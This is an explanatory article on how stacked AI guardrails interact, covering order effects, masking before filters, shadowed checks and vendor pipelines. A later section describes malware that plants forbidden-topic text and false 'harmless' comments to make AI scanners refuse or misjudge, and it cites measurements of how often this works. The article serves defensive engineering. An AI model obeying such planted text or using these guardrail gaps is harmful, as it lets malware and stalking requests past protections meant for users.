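# How AI guardrails interact: filters that disable, contradict or depend on one another

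## What guardrails do and what counts as an interaction between them

A guardrail is a check that a company places around a language model when turning it into a product. Most models are already trained to decline some requests, but a guardrail works outside that training. It inspects, changes, blocks or escalates a request, a response or an action that the model proposes. Products tend to have several guardrails, both to address different risks, such as fraud and leaks of personal data, and because developers hope that one check will catch what another misses. A model's stack consists of all the guardrails around it, their order and the rule that combines their decisions.

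Developers normally test each guardrail alone. In the finished product, however, a guardrail may receive text that another guardrail has rewritten, or it may never run because an earlier check has already decided the outcome. The combined system can then allow a request that, in testing, one guardrail blocked, or refuse a request that every guardrail allowed. Engineers call these differences interaction effects, and testing each guardrail separately does not reveal them.

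### One refund request, step by step

An imaginary online shop has a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model. A customer, Maria Lund, writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives her order number, and asks for a 40-euro refund to the card she paid with. The request is harmless and the shop wants to grant it.

Her message first reaches an input filter, a guardrail that reads what goes into the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI agents (models that can act through software tools), describes input filtering as removing or modifying bad inputs before they enter the process. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of filter. Moderation services from the large model providers compute a risk score and withhold anything above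 a threshold. Small classifiers do much the same. Large language models follow written moderation instructions and answer accept or reject, and are typically five to ten times slower than the classifiers. All five authors work for Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrail is in the comparison. A language model that developers have trained or prompted to sort text into allowed and forbidden is called a guard model.

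The shop's input filter finds nothing wrong and returns the verdict "allow". The other possible verdicts were to block the message, rewrite it, let it through with a warning attached, or send it to another reviewer, such as a slower guard model or a person.

A masking step then replaces Maria's name with a placeholder so that the model never receives it. This is a rewriting guardrail because it changes the text it passes on. The model drafts an apology and proposes a refund of 40 euros to the original card. Before Maria sees the draft, an output filter checks it for insults, other customers' data and promises the shop cannot keep, and allows it. Finally, a permission check lets the assistant issue the refund because the amount is below the shop's limit and the card matches the order.

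Maria's refund request had to get past four guardrails and the model's own training. Many stacks apply a veto rule, under which a single block stops a request. The shop must also decide whether a guardrail that times out or returns no usable verdict lets the request through (fails open) or stops it (fails closed).

Two kinds of error can occur. A miss is a harmful text that a guardrail accepts, and Kuamr and colleagues measure it as the probability of acceptance given that the text is harmful. For a whole product, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful response or action. The opposite error is a false refusal, a harmless request that gets no answer. It makes no difference to Maria whether a filter or the model turned her away, but the engineer who has to fix the error needs to know which one did. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026),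 a study of a filter that scores texts for harmfulness, counts filter blocks and model refusals separately. The unprotected model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%), and with Jev in place the number fell to 17 (2.4%). On harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection chosen to look dangerous, Jev stopped 24 and the model refused another three, so most of the false refusals came from the filter. Even these counts need manual checking, because one of the three refusals that the study's keyword detector recorded before the filter was added was in fact a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

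### When the whole departs from its parts

An interaction effect is a difference between what the assembled stack does and what tests of its parts, taken one at a time, predict. To make that exact, fix one request, x. Remove every guardrail except one, send x through the product, and note whether the remaining guardrail lets it pass. Repeat this for each guardrail, and once more with no guardrails at all, to find out whether the model itself answers. Write vᵢ(x) = 1 if part i passes the request alone and 0 if it does not, counting a rewrite or a warning as a pass. The tests then predict

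predicted(x) = v₁(x) × v₂(x) × … × vₙ(x),

which equals 1, an answer, only if every part passed the request. There is an interaction effect on x whenever the real outcome differs from this product. If the prediction was 0 and the stack answers anyway, something has undone a block. If the prediction was 1 and the stack refuses, the guardrails have jointly stopped a request that none of them stops alone.

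The prediction assumes that whatever is blocked in testing will also be blocked in the product. This is naive, but most people would read separate test results this way. Because guard models and language models can respond differently to the same text on different runs, a tester has to compare rates over many requests and allow for chance before claiming an effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that separate measurements do not predict the assembled stack in either direction, since one safeguard can change what later ones receive.

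An interaction effect can be beneficial. Suppose the shop's output filter blocks any reply that contains a customer's full name. Tested alone, the filter would block the assistant's polite reply to Maria, a false refusal, because the model tends to repeat names. In the full stack, the masking step hides her name before the message reaches the model, so the model has no name to repeat and the reply goes through.

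### Four ways it happens

Two guardrails are order-dependent when the outcome changes with the order in which they run. Suppose the shop keeps a list of names from earlier refund frauds, and an input filter checks each message against it. If the filter runs before masking, it blocks a known fraudster. If masking runs first, the filter receives a placeholder instead of his name, finds no match and lets him through. Both guardrails work correctly in either order, and only the text that the filter receives changes.

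One check can also disable another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) measures the downsides, in ordinary use, of defences against memory poisoning, the planting of harmful entries in an agent's stored memory. When the experimenters wrapped four defences around one another on the same memory store, one of them, a reranker, could no longer reach the store and failed on every question. The fault caused a crash, which is hard to overlook, and they fixed it before the runs they report. They point out that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result. In a live product, a disabled check would leave a gap if it were set to fail open and block every request if it were set to fail closed.

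When guardrails give contradictory verdicts, the stack needs a rule to settle them, and that rule can produce an interaction effect. The shop might have a permission rule that approves refunds under 50 euros for long-standing customers, and a classifier that blocks refunds resembling known fraud. If the two disagree under a veto rule, the block wins. That is the result expected from testing the classifier alone, so disagreement by itself is not an interaction effect. If the stack instead follows the first rule that applies, and the approval comes first, the shop pays the refund even though the classifier blocks the same request when tested alone. The classifier is then a shadowed check for small refunds to long-standing customers, because an earlier rule decides those cases before they reach it.

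In the last kind of interaction, one check depends on the result of an earlier one. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* describes a setup with output review, in which Jev scores the incoming prompt and blocks it if the score is above an upper threshold. If the score falls in a middle range, the model answers and Jev then checks the answer. If the score is low, the model answers and Jev does not check the answer. Even an output check that did very well when tested separately would therefore miss a harmful answer to a prompt with a low score.

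The boundaries between these kinds are blurred, but in practice we can separate them by asking what happened to the guardrail that failed to act. With order dependence, it ran on text that another guardrail had altered. With a silenced guardrail, it should have run but could not. With contradictory verdicts, it reached a decision, but a rule of precedence set that decision aside or made it superfluous. With a check that depends on an earlier result, the stack worked as designed and skipped or adjusted the check because of an earlier score. A stack may have more than one of these problems at a time.

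### Weak filters and shared misses

Many failures in a stack of guardrails are not interactions. Suppose the output filter recognises card numbers only when they are written in the usual groups of four digits. It will miss a number with any other spacing, both in the product and when tested alone. The isolated test therefore correctly predicts the failure in the product, and the filter can be improved without knowing anything about the other guardrails.

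Shared misses are harder to tell apart from interactions, because they too make a stack perform worse than its test results suggest. If two fraud filters each miss 10 out of 100 fraudulent requests, and eight of those ten are the same cleverly worded requests, then eight get past both filters. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate of only one, because it assumes that the misses are uncorrelated. Both filters returned "allow" on each of those eight requests when tested alone, so predicted(x) = 1, and the stack did what its parts predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise separate whether two safeguards fail together on one input from what an attacker achieves against the assembled pipeline.

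These problems need different remedies. When filters miss the same requests, a developer needs to add one that fails on different requests. Adding that filter won't fix a masking step in the wrong place.

A borderline case involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique many assistants use to fetch documents and add them to the model's prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested how this extra text affects guardrails. The added text changed the verdicts of input guardrails in 10.9% of cases on average and those of output guardrails in 8.4%, mostly from correct to incorrect. Suppose the shop's assistant fetches the returns policy, and this causes the output filter, a guard model that reads both the prompt and the reply, to miss an abusive reply. This is a weak filter rather than an interaction between guardrails, because retrieval is not a guardrail and the miss would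 remain if the shop removed every other guardrail and left retrieval running.

Suppose instead that the extra text comes from the input filter, which returned "warn" and added a paragraph of caution to the prompt. The guard model misses the abusive reply because of that paragraph, and would catch it if the input filter were removed. The guard model has the same weakness in both cases, but this one meets the definition of an interaction effect because another guardrail triggers the weakness. Testing the guard model alone on the longer text would have exposed the problem, but only someone who already suspected the input filter would think to test that text.

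The same experiments show that the result of testing a guardrail alone on inputs may not hold for outputs. GPT-oss-20B ranked second for robustness on inputs but last on outputs. A developer who moves a guard model from one position to the other and relies on the old test result has no valid baseline for judging the stack, and may mistake the model's own weakness for an interaction between guardrails.

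### From telephone features to protected models

Telephone engineers ran into this problem long before language models had filters. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, trace the idea to the optional features that subscribers could add to a basic telephone line. Engineers might design and test these features independently, and some conflicted when used together. For example, a subscriber with both call waiting and call forwarding on busy might be on the phone when a second call arrives. Call waiting should signal the new call and call forwarding should send it elsewhere, but the line cannot do both with the same call.

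*FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), written at AT&T, gives a general definition. Software engineers describe a system as a base plus features, B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on, and an interaction is any way in which one feature modifies or influences another in determining what the whole system does. One of Zave's examples resembles a guardrail stack. Carol has blocked all calls from Alice. Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to Carol. The forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is responsible for that leg of the call. The blocking feature finds Bob's number on the call, so Carol's phone rings. The masking step that hid a fraudster's name from the shop's filter likewise removed the information that another feature needed.

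Zave also insists that some interactions are good, and complains that most of the literature assumes otherwise. When a line is busy, several features may be ready to handle the call, and a priority rule lets only the highest-ranking one act. The others stay idle, as the designers intended, even though their own descriptions require them to act. The shadowed fraud check has the same structure, which is one reason nobody can tell from the rule list alone whether a shadowed check is good or bad.

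Machine learning made the problem worse. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, first give an example from ordinary software, two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One turns a code in square brackets into a weather report, and the other turns typed smileys into pictures. The weather code ends in the characters of a smiley, so if the smiley plugin runs first, it mangles the code, even though each plugin works as specified. A learned component, they argue, doesn't even have a specification, only an average score over examples. They describe an image-captioning system that chains three models together. It captioned one photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the first model's list of objects, the caption got worse, describing a person in glasses holding a teddy bear on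 top of a keyboard. Guard models are also learned components, so improving one doesn't guarantee that the stack improves, and only a test of the whole stack can show whether it has.

Research on conflicts between protections began with protections inside the model, which act during training. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, paired three ways of proving who owns a model or its data with two other protections. The ownership methods were:

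- backdoor watermarking, which trains the model to give preset answers to a hundred unusual images;
- radioactive data, which leaves a faint trace in any model that trains on specially altered images;
- dataset inference, which compares a suspect model's behaviour on the owner's training data with the original's.

They paired each of these with differentially private training, which limits how much any single training example can influence the model, and with adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted images so that small distortions no longer cause errors, making six pairs. They trained models with each protection alone five times and with each pair ten times on three sets of small images, for more than 1,000 models in all.

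They defined a conflict in advance. A pair conflicted if ordinary accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the level with one protection alone, if accuracy on distorted images fell by more than 10, or if accuracy on the watermark images fell by more than 30. For the other two ownership methods, the pair had to reach a minimum strength of evidence. They then used statistical tests to check whether each difference was real and within those limits. Three of the six pairs conflicted.

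| Ownership method | With differentially private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermarking | Conflict: watermark accuracy fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.12–0.36 | Conflict: accuracy on distorted images fell from 0.69 to 0.51 and from 0.82 to 0.65 on two of the three image sets |
| Radioactive data | No conflict: a weaker trace, still strong enough to use | Conflict: the trace fell from 0.19–0.28 to 0.003 or less, below the minimum of 0.01 |
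| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

The clash between watermarking and private training makes sense in hindsight, because a watermark works by having the model memorise a few odd examples, which private training is designed to prevent. The clash between watermarking and adversarial training surprised Szyller and Asokan, because the watermark survived but the model became less resistant to distorted images. They also tried applying private training only to the main data and not to the watermark images. Watermark accuracy recovered to 0.97 and 0.99 on two image sets and to 0.67 on the third, though they doubt whether the result still counts as private. The same approach did little for the two conflicts with adversarial training. Dataset inference avoided these conflicts, but in a separate experiment it wrongly identified an independently trained model as stolen.

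These early results concern small image classifiers and protections that change the model itself, so the numbers don't show how filters around a chatbot would perform. Those filters can still be tested the same way, by comparing how each performs alone with how it performs alongside others.

In the survey *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) widened the question from pairs of defences to the effect of one defence on risks its designers did not have in mind. For instance, adversarial training makes it easier to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. They conjectured that overfitting and memorisation cause most such side effects, and used this to predict two new ones, which their experiments confirmed. This explanation is useful for classifiers, but guardrails that pass text to one another can interact without any training, so interactions in a stack need a different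 explanation.

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) later turned this work into software, a Python library with attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. It distinguishes conflicts among defences from unintended interactions between a defence and some other risk, and its experiments deal with the latter. One experiment fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on data that included poisoned records, which teach the model to misbehave on a hidden signal. Private training is not intended as a defence against poisoning, but with 67 poisoned records among 67,349, the strictest privacy setting cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 673 poisoned records the attack still worked about half the time, and with 3,367 it succeeded in 98.6% of cases, practically as often as without protection. A team that tested only one of these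 amounts could therefore have reported anything from a strong beneficial interaction to almost none.

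## When the order of the checks changes the result

In the imaginary shop, a filter with a list of known fraudsters stopped one of them when it ran before the masking step but missed him when it ran after it. Many other pairs of checks give the same result in either order. Writing each guardrail as a function helps show which pairs are safe to swap.

### When two checks can change places

A guardrail g takes a text t and returns a verdict v and a text t′, which goes on to the next guardrail:

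g(t) = (v, t′).

A guardrail that only blocks leaves the text alone, so t′ = t. A rewriting guardrail may return something different.

If two filters, A and B, can only allow or block a text, and either can veto it, their order doesn't change the verdict. Let a(t) be 1 if A allows text t and 0 if A blocks it, and define b(t) the same way for B. Neither filter changes t, so both check the same text. The request gets through exactly when a(t) × b(t) = 1 if A runs first, or b(t) × a(t) = 1 if B runs first, and these products are equal. The verdict is also the same whether the stack stops at the first block or runs both filters, because a single 0 makes the product 0. Only the customer's error message might differ.

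This argument holds for any number of filters, as long as they only block, keep no memory of earlier requests, and all read the same text.

Rewriting breaks it. Let m(t) be the masked version of t. If filter A runs before the masking step, its verdict is a(t). If it runs after, its verdict is a(m(t)). The order is harmless only if

a(m(t)) = a(t) for every text t,

which means that masking never removes or adds anything the filter relies on. A filter for swear words meets this condition when the masking step hides only names, barring a few unlucky surnames. A filter for names does not.

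For order not to matter, two rewriting guardrails, m₁ and m₂, must produce the same text either way: m₁(m₂(t)) = m₂(m₁(t)). Suppose m₁ masks names, m₂ masks e-mail addresses, and a customer's address consists of her name and her employer's domain. If m₂ runs first, it replaces the whole address with a placeholder. If m₁ runs first, it replaces the name, and m₂ may then fail to detect what remains as an address, letting the employer's domain reach the model. Order can have a subtler effect when the masking step is a learned model. Amazon Web Services describes its filter for sensitive information as probabilistic and dependent on context, so an earlier rewrite could change what such a filter detects even in words that the rewrite left alone.

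Order can also matter when a check keeps a record of earlier messages. Suppose the shop allows each customer three messages an hour, also blocks abusive messages, and stops checking at the first block. A customer sends two abusive messages and then two polite ones. If the counter runs first, it counts all four and blocks the last polite message. If the abuse filter runs first, the counter receives only the polite messages and allows both. Running both checks on every message, even after a block, would remove this difference. But order would still matter if the abuse filter also lowered the customer's hourly limit, because the counter would apply the old limit if it ran first and the new one if it ran second.

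The order of the checks matters when an "allow" ends the checking early. To save time, the shop might let any message that matches a stock question about parcel tracking skip the remaining checks. If this shortcut runs before the abuse filter, a matching message that also contains a threat goes through, though the filter would have stopped it had it run first. The stack no longer follows a pure veto rule, because an approval can prevent a later check from blocking the message.

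### Masking a name before or after the filter

An office assistant that can search the web might have two guardrails. One blocks requests to locate a named private person, to avoid helping stalkers. The other replaces every name with [PERSON]. A user asks for Maria Lund's home address and mentions her employer and her town.

If the filter runs first, it finds the name of a private individual and blocks the request. If masking runs first, the filter receives a request for the home address of [PERSON], who could be private, public or fictional, and allows it because the text names no private individual. The filter would have blocked the request if tested alone, so this is an interaction effect.

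The harm depends on the rest of the stack. The model also receives the placeholder, so it can't search for the name. But the text still includes the employer and the town, which may be enough to find her. Some stacks restore masked names at a later step. If that happened before the web search, the assistant would run the search the filter is meant to prevent.

The developer could set the filter to block any request for the address of [PERSON], but it would then wrongly refuse a pupil who asks where Napoleon lived on Saint Helena. The filter would have allowed that question if it still contained his name.

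Running the filter first has a different drawback if the filter is an outside moderation service. The name, the employer and the town leave the company unmasked. So do the names in every harmless request, and harmless requests will be most of the traffic. A test of the attack success rate would not detect this masking failure, because the filter's verdicts are still right and the test measures only whether harmful requests succeed.

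Masking first doesn't guarantee privacy either. API7's guide *Enforce AI Guardrails and Protect PII* describes a gateway between a company's applications and its models that uses a language model for masking. The gateway sends the original request to the masking model and continues with the masked copy it returns. API7 warns that the masking model's provider still receives the unmasked text, and recommends a trusted provider or a self-hosted model. But the guide's sample configuration sends both the masking call and the main call to GPT-4o at OpenAI, so OpenAI receives the unmasked text anyway. The pattern filter runs after the masking call, so it can't protect the masking model from a hostile message.

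### What the remedies cost

A company can run the location filter on its own machines, on the original text, and then mask the name before sending anything to an outside service. This lets the filter use the name without revealing it to the outside service. But the company has to host and update the filter, and one small enough to run cheaply may be less accurate than the outside service. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, supports a similar arrangement. Its guardrails run in order of priority number, and Writer tells customers to give the built-in sensitive-data check the lowest number if it must inspect a request before an external guardrail does. When the built-in check blocks a request, the later guardrails do not run.

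More informative placeholders are another option. AWS replaces names with numbered tags such as [NAME-1] in prompts to Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, which can keep two people in one message apart. Numbered tags still wouldn't help the location filter, because its result depends on whether the person is private. A tag like [PRIVATE PERSON 1] would help, but the masking step would then have to classify people as private or public, which is much harder than spotting a name. If it wrongly labels Maria a public figure, the filter will treat her as one too. The developer also has to retest the filter on tagged text, and each extra detail in a tag reveals a little more about the person.

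The filter can also run twice, once before masking and once after. The second run catches anything masking introduced, but the first is still needed because the second can't check names that masking removed. If the filter is a guard model that takes 200 milliseconds, the second run adds another 200 milliseconds to every request that passes and roughly doubles the bill for the model. Harmless requests also face two chances of refusal. If each run wrongly refused 2% of them independently, the two together would refuse 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. The real figure would probably be closer to 2%, because the same filter tends to repeat its mistakes on nearly identical text.

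### Why software engineers validate last

An older rule in software security is that an input should be in its final form before it is checked. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, has listed violations of this rule since 2006. Its entry *CWE-179* defines early validation as checking an input before a protection mechanism modifies it, so the modification can create dangerous content after the check.

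MITRE's *CWE-180* deals with canonicalisation, the conversion of different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form. Its sample program is meant to give access to only one folder. The program checks that a file path begins with the folder's name and then simplifies the path. But a path can begin in the permitted folder and then point back out of it, which the check misses because it runs before the simplification. The corrected program simplifies the path first and then checks it. MITRE also warns against decoding an input twice, because the second decoding can produce something that no check has examined. The same problem arises in a guardrail stack when a filter reads an encoded message and a later step decodes it.

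The entry closest to a rewriting guardrail is MITRE's *CWE-181*, in which a program checks its input before cleaning it. For example, the program looks for a forbidden sequence of characters, finds none, and then deletes a different character that it treats as unsafe. The deletion joins the characters on either side, which together form the forbidden sequence. A guardrail that cuts phrases out of a prompt could likewise join two harmless fragments into a harmful one, though putting a placeholder in the gap makes this less likely. MITRE calls this category "probably under-studied", and notes under CWE-179 that most reported cases involve file paths, although the concept applies wherever validation occurs.

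Taken literally, the rule would put masking before the location filter, and that order fails. Masking removes information that the filter needs, whereas a simplified file path still leads to the same file. Decoding and standardising should therefore come before the filters. Masking should come after any filter that needs the masked details, and another check should follow if masking could create something forbidden.

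### The same verdict at a different price

The order of checks can matter even when it doesn't change the verdict. MITRE's *CWE-696*, the parent entry for behaviour in the wrong order, includes an example program that loads a whole file into memory and only then checks whether the user may read it. The program refuses an unauthorised user, but only after doing the resource-intensive work of loading the file.

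The same waste occurs in a stack of guardrails. Suppose a word filter takes 1 ms and blocks 5% of requests, a guard model takes 200 ms and blocks 10%, and the stack stops at the first block. With the word filter first, the average time is

1 + 0.95 × 200 = 191 ms.

With the guard model first, it is

200 + 0.90 × 1 = 200.9 ms.

More generally, if check i takes time cᵢ and blocks a share pᵢ of all requests, running check 1 first gives an average of c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂. Comparing this with the reverse order shows that check 1 should go first when

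c₁/p₁ < c₂/p₂.

The ratio is the time a check spends for each request it blocks, here 20 ms for the word filter and 2,000 ms for the guard model. Moving the word filter to second place would save time only if it blocked fewer than one request in 2,000. The calculation is harder for longer stacks because it depends on the share of the remaining requests that each check blocks, which shrinks when filters catch the same requests.

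The average is a little misleading, though. A request that passes both checks takes 201 ms in either order, so honest customers don't get faster responses. The company still benefits, because the guard model processes 50,000 fewer requests per million.

The larger saving comes from blocking a prompt before the main model runs. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer whose guardrail blocks a prompt pays for checking the prompt but not for the model. If the guardrail blocks the response instead, the customer pays for checking both texts and for generating the response. Some of this expense is unavoidable, because an input filter can't catch an insult that the model hasn't written yet.

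### Running checks side by side

Checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Three guard models that need 200, 180 and 150 ms take 530 ms one after another and 200 ms in parallel. This does help honest customers, who wait for every check. But the company loses the savings from early blocks, because every guard model now starts work on every request. Running checks in parallel also saves little time when one check takes much longer than the others. For the word filter and guard model above, it lowers the average wait only from 191 to 190.05 ms, even if the wait ends as soon as either check blocks the request.

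The data company Databricks combines parallel and sequential checks, according to its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*. Customers can set up to three blocking guardrails and one rewriting guardrail for inputs, and the same for outputs. The blocking guardrails run in parallel, and the first one to block ends the process. The rewriting guardrail starts only if they all allow the text.

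A guardrail that rewrites text can't simply run at the same time as the others, because it changes the text they check. Suppose one guardrail masks names and another masks card numbers, and both start from the original message at the same time. Each produces a version in which the other kind of data is still visible. If the system keeps whichever version arrives last, the model receives either the name or the card number, and which one may vary from run to run. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, warns of such race conditions (errors that depend on timing) and recommends running guardrails in sequence when they change the input. A developer could instead give every guardrail a fixed copy of the original and merge the changes afterwards. The result would no longer depend on timing, but every guardrail would receive unmasked text,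 and someone would have to decide how to handle overlapping changes.

The main model can also start at the same time as the input checks, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If the checks find the request unsafe, the toolkit cancels or discards the response. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% wait less, but the company pays for some text that it throws away. Masking doesn't work with this method, because the model would already be processing the unmasked message. The NVIDIA engine that offers speculative generation supports checks for unsafe content, off-topic requests and attempts to get round the model's rules, but not masking.

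A system can easily discard a paragraph that fails a check, but if an agent has already cancelled an order or sent an e-mail, a later check can't undo it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents, recommends finishing the check before the agent starts if starting it would be too costly or risky, and running the two in parallel if speed matters more.

### The order in current products

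Whether the location filter receives Maria Lund's name depends partly on which product the company buys. *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, from Cloudera, another data company, describes the most rigid order, with five steps before the model and four after it. A keyword filter runs first, then Presidio, an open-source tool, finds and masks personal data. The customer's own checks and the guard models run later. Only the keyword filter receives the original text, and it can't tell a private person from a public one. A location filter that analyses meaning would have to work from the masked version.

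| Product | Documented order on the input side | What a filter that analyses meaning reads |
|---|---|---|
| API7 | Masking, pattern filter, moderation service | Masked text |
| Cloudera | Keyword filter, masking, customer's own checks, guard model for tool results, guard model for user messages | Masked text |
| Databricks | Blocking guardrails in parallel, then one rewriting guardrail | Original text |
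| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | The sample configuration lists two checks and then masking; parallel running is optional | Original text, if the guardrails run as listed |
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | All configured policies in parallel | Probably the original text, since nothing runs earlier |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks either before the agent starts or alongside it | Original text, unless the developer masks it beforehand |

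A developer can't always tell from the configuration file the order in which the checks run. In API7's gateway, each component's phase and priority determine when it runs. Moving the pattern filter above the masking step in the file changes nothing, though the developer might well believe that the filter now reads the names before they are masked.

Databricks' order can produce a shadowed check when a customer switches on two ready-made guardrails for inputs. One blocks any message that contains personal data and the other masks the data, and both cover the same six types: names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers, credit card numbers and physical addresses. The blocking guardrail runs first and stops the message, so the masking guardrail handles only the cases that the first one missed. If masking ran first, as it does at API7, the message would go through with placeholders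 and the blocking guardrail would find nothing. Maria signs her refund request with her name, so she would get an error message if blocking ran first and her 40 euros if masking did.

A guardrail that rewrites prompts may start blocking them when the company changes its model provider. Redpanda, a software company, documents this behavior in its Agentic Data Plane, which applies guardrails to requests for models. Its policy for sensitive information masks the data in a prompt and sends the prompt on if the provider is Amazon Bedrock, but blocks the request with other providers. After a switch from Bedrock, Maria's message would fail although nobody had edited the policy.

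The order of the checks after the model also matters. In Cloudera's sequence, a step that can mask or restore names comes before the guard model that reads the reply. If that step restored Maria's name, the guard model would have a chance to catch an address that the earlier checks had let through. API7's masking component works only on requests, so a developer who wants to mask replies needs another tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs output guardrails only on the last agent in a workflow, so text that one agent hands to the next doesn't go through an output guardrail on the way. Tool guardrails run before and after every call to the tools they protect.

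### Order effects inside the model

Product documentation describes the order of the checks, but finding out how much the order matters takes experiments. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues ran an early set for *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), which studied changes to the model itself. They tested 417 combinations of methods that correct facts in a model, make it smaller, or make it forget dangerous knowledge, mostly on Llama-3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

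For each pair they applied the methods in both orders and scored the results from 0 to 1. Order sensitivity is the distance between the scores:

|score(A, then B) − score(B, then A)|.

The paper also reports an order-free error, which is 1 minus the better of the two scores. (The printed formula uses the worse score, but the paper's description and results match the better one.) The score for each order can be calculated from this error and the order sensitivity. When fine-tuning, used here to correct facts, was combined with an unlearning method called gradient difference, the error was 0.01 and the order sensitivity 0.67. The corrections therefore scored 0.99 in one order and 0.32 in the other. With RMU, another unlearning method, the same corrections scored at least 0.99 in both orders, so the choice of method can nearly eliminate an order effect.

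No single order was best. GPTQ and AWQ both shrink a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, yet corrections survived better when they came before GPTQ and after AWQ. The comparison is imperfect because most compression methods have to be undone before a model can be edited, so when compression came first, Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to compress the model again after the edit. When they repeated the tests on two more models, the results for corrections combined with compression also varied more between models than the other results did.

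As with the earlier tests on image classifiers, the size of these effects doesn't carry over to guardrails, but the risk of missing an effect by measuring the wrong thing does. When MEMIT, a method for correcting facts, was combined with Wanda, which removes less important parameters, the corrections scored 0.95 in the better order and 0.71 in the worse one. The two orders scored almost exactly the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam often used to check a model's general ability.

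## How one safety mechanism can stop another from working

One safety mechanism can keep another from running at all, or discard its result before anyone can use it. For example, a content filter may delete a malware analysis, a wrapper may hide an agent's memory from a check, or a time limit may expire before a verdict arrives.

### A refusal inside a malware scanner

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Some packages contain malware, so many development teams use a language model to check packages before installing them. A model can often identify what deliberately scrambled code does when a scanner that follows fixed rules can't.

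A simple scanner sends the model an instruction to act as a malware analyst, followed by the suspicious file. If the model describes the file as dangerous, the scanner blocks the package. Otherwise it allows the installation, which is a problem because it treats a missing verdict the same as a clean one.

In June 2026 the security company Socket reported malicious PyPI packages that seemed designed to exploit this gap. The main file opened with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. The comment contained fake instructions and text on subjects that AI companies train their models to refuse, and the malware came after it. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's explanation that such text can make a weak scanner refuse the task, confuse its model or make it reach a verdict before it gets to the malicious code.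 According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, the malware searched developers' machines for cloud credentials and the keys they use to publish packages. The first wave included 37 malicious package files.

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the same trick in an npm package. Attackers who write text for AI scanners usually want a false "clean" verdict, but these attackers only needed the model to stop answering. Cohen, who works for the software security company JFrog, gave the file to several models in the modes people normally use: chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local machine. Claude's content filter blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked Gemini's response through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and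 reported both the planted text and the hidden code.

In the blocked cases, Cohen often saw the model begin to point out the suspicious code before the filter deleted its answer and substituted a refusal. A scanner that treats a missing answer as "nothing found" then installs the malware, even though both checks flagged the file. Separate tests miss this interaction effect because they predict that the package will be blocked, as it would have been without the filter.

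Cohen tested one file at one point in time, and he expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised inert planted text, some of it on forbidden subjects, in all seven tests, and the text had no effect on its analysis. The difference from Cohen's results could come from the wording, the model version or a filter outside the model.

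The security company ESET reported a related case later in 2026. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that downloads further malware. The attackers had put a decoy request on a forbidden subject in one of the script's comments. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI scanner, but gives no evidence that the comment stopped one from working.

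### How often planted text changes the verdict

In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples that contain text aimed at AI analysis. Cisco Talos, the security group that published his work, collected them between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. They take almost no effort to add, and one comment falsely describing a program as harmless appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

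Cloudflare (2026) ran a larger experiment, but it planted claims that the code was safe instead of text meant to provoke a refusal. Its figures therefore measure how planted text changes a model's verdict, not how often forbidden subjects stop a scanner from working. The company took 100 malicious or abusive scripts from its own hosting platform, inserted between one and 1,000 reassuring comments into each, and had seven unnamed models judge the results in 18,400 calls. The table gives the share of scripts that each model flagged as malicious.

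| Model | No planted comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier model 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier model 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper model 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper model 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper model 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper model 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

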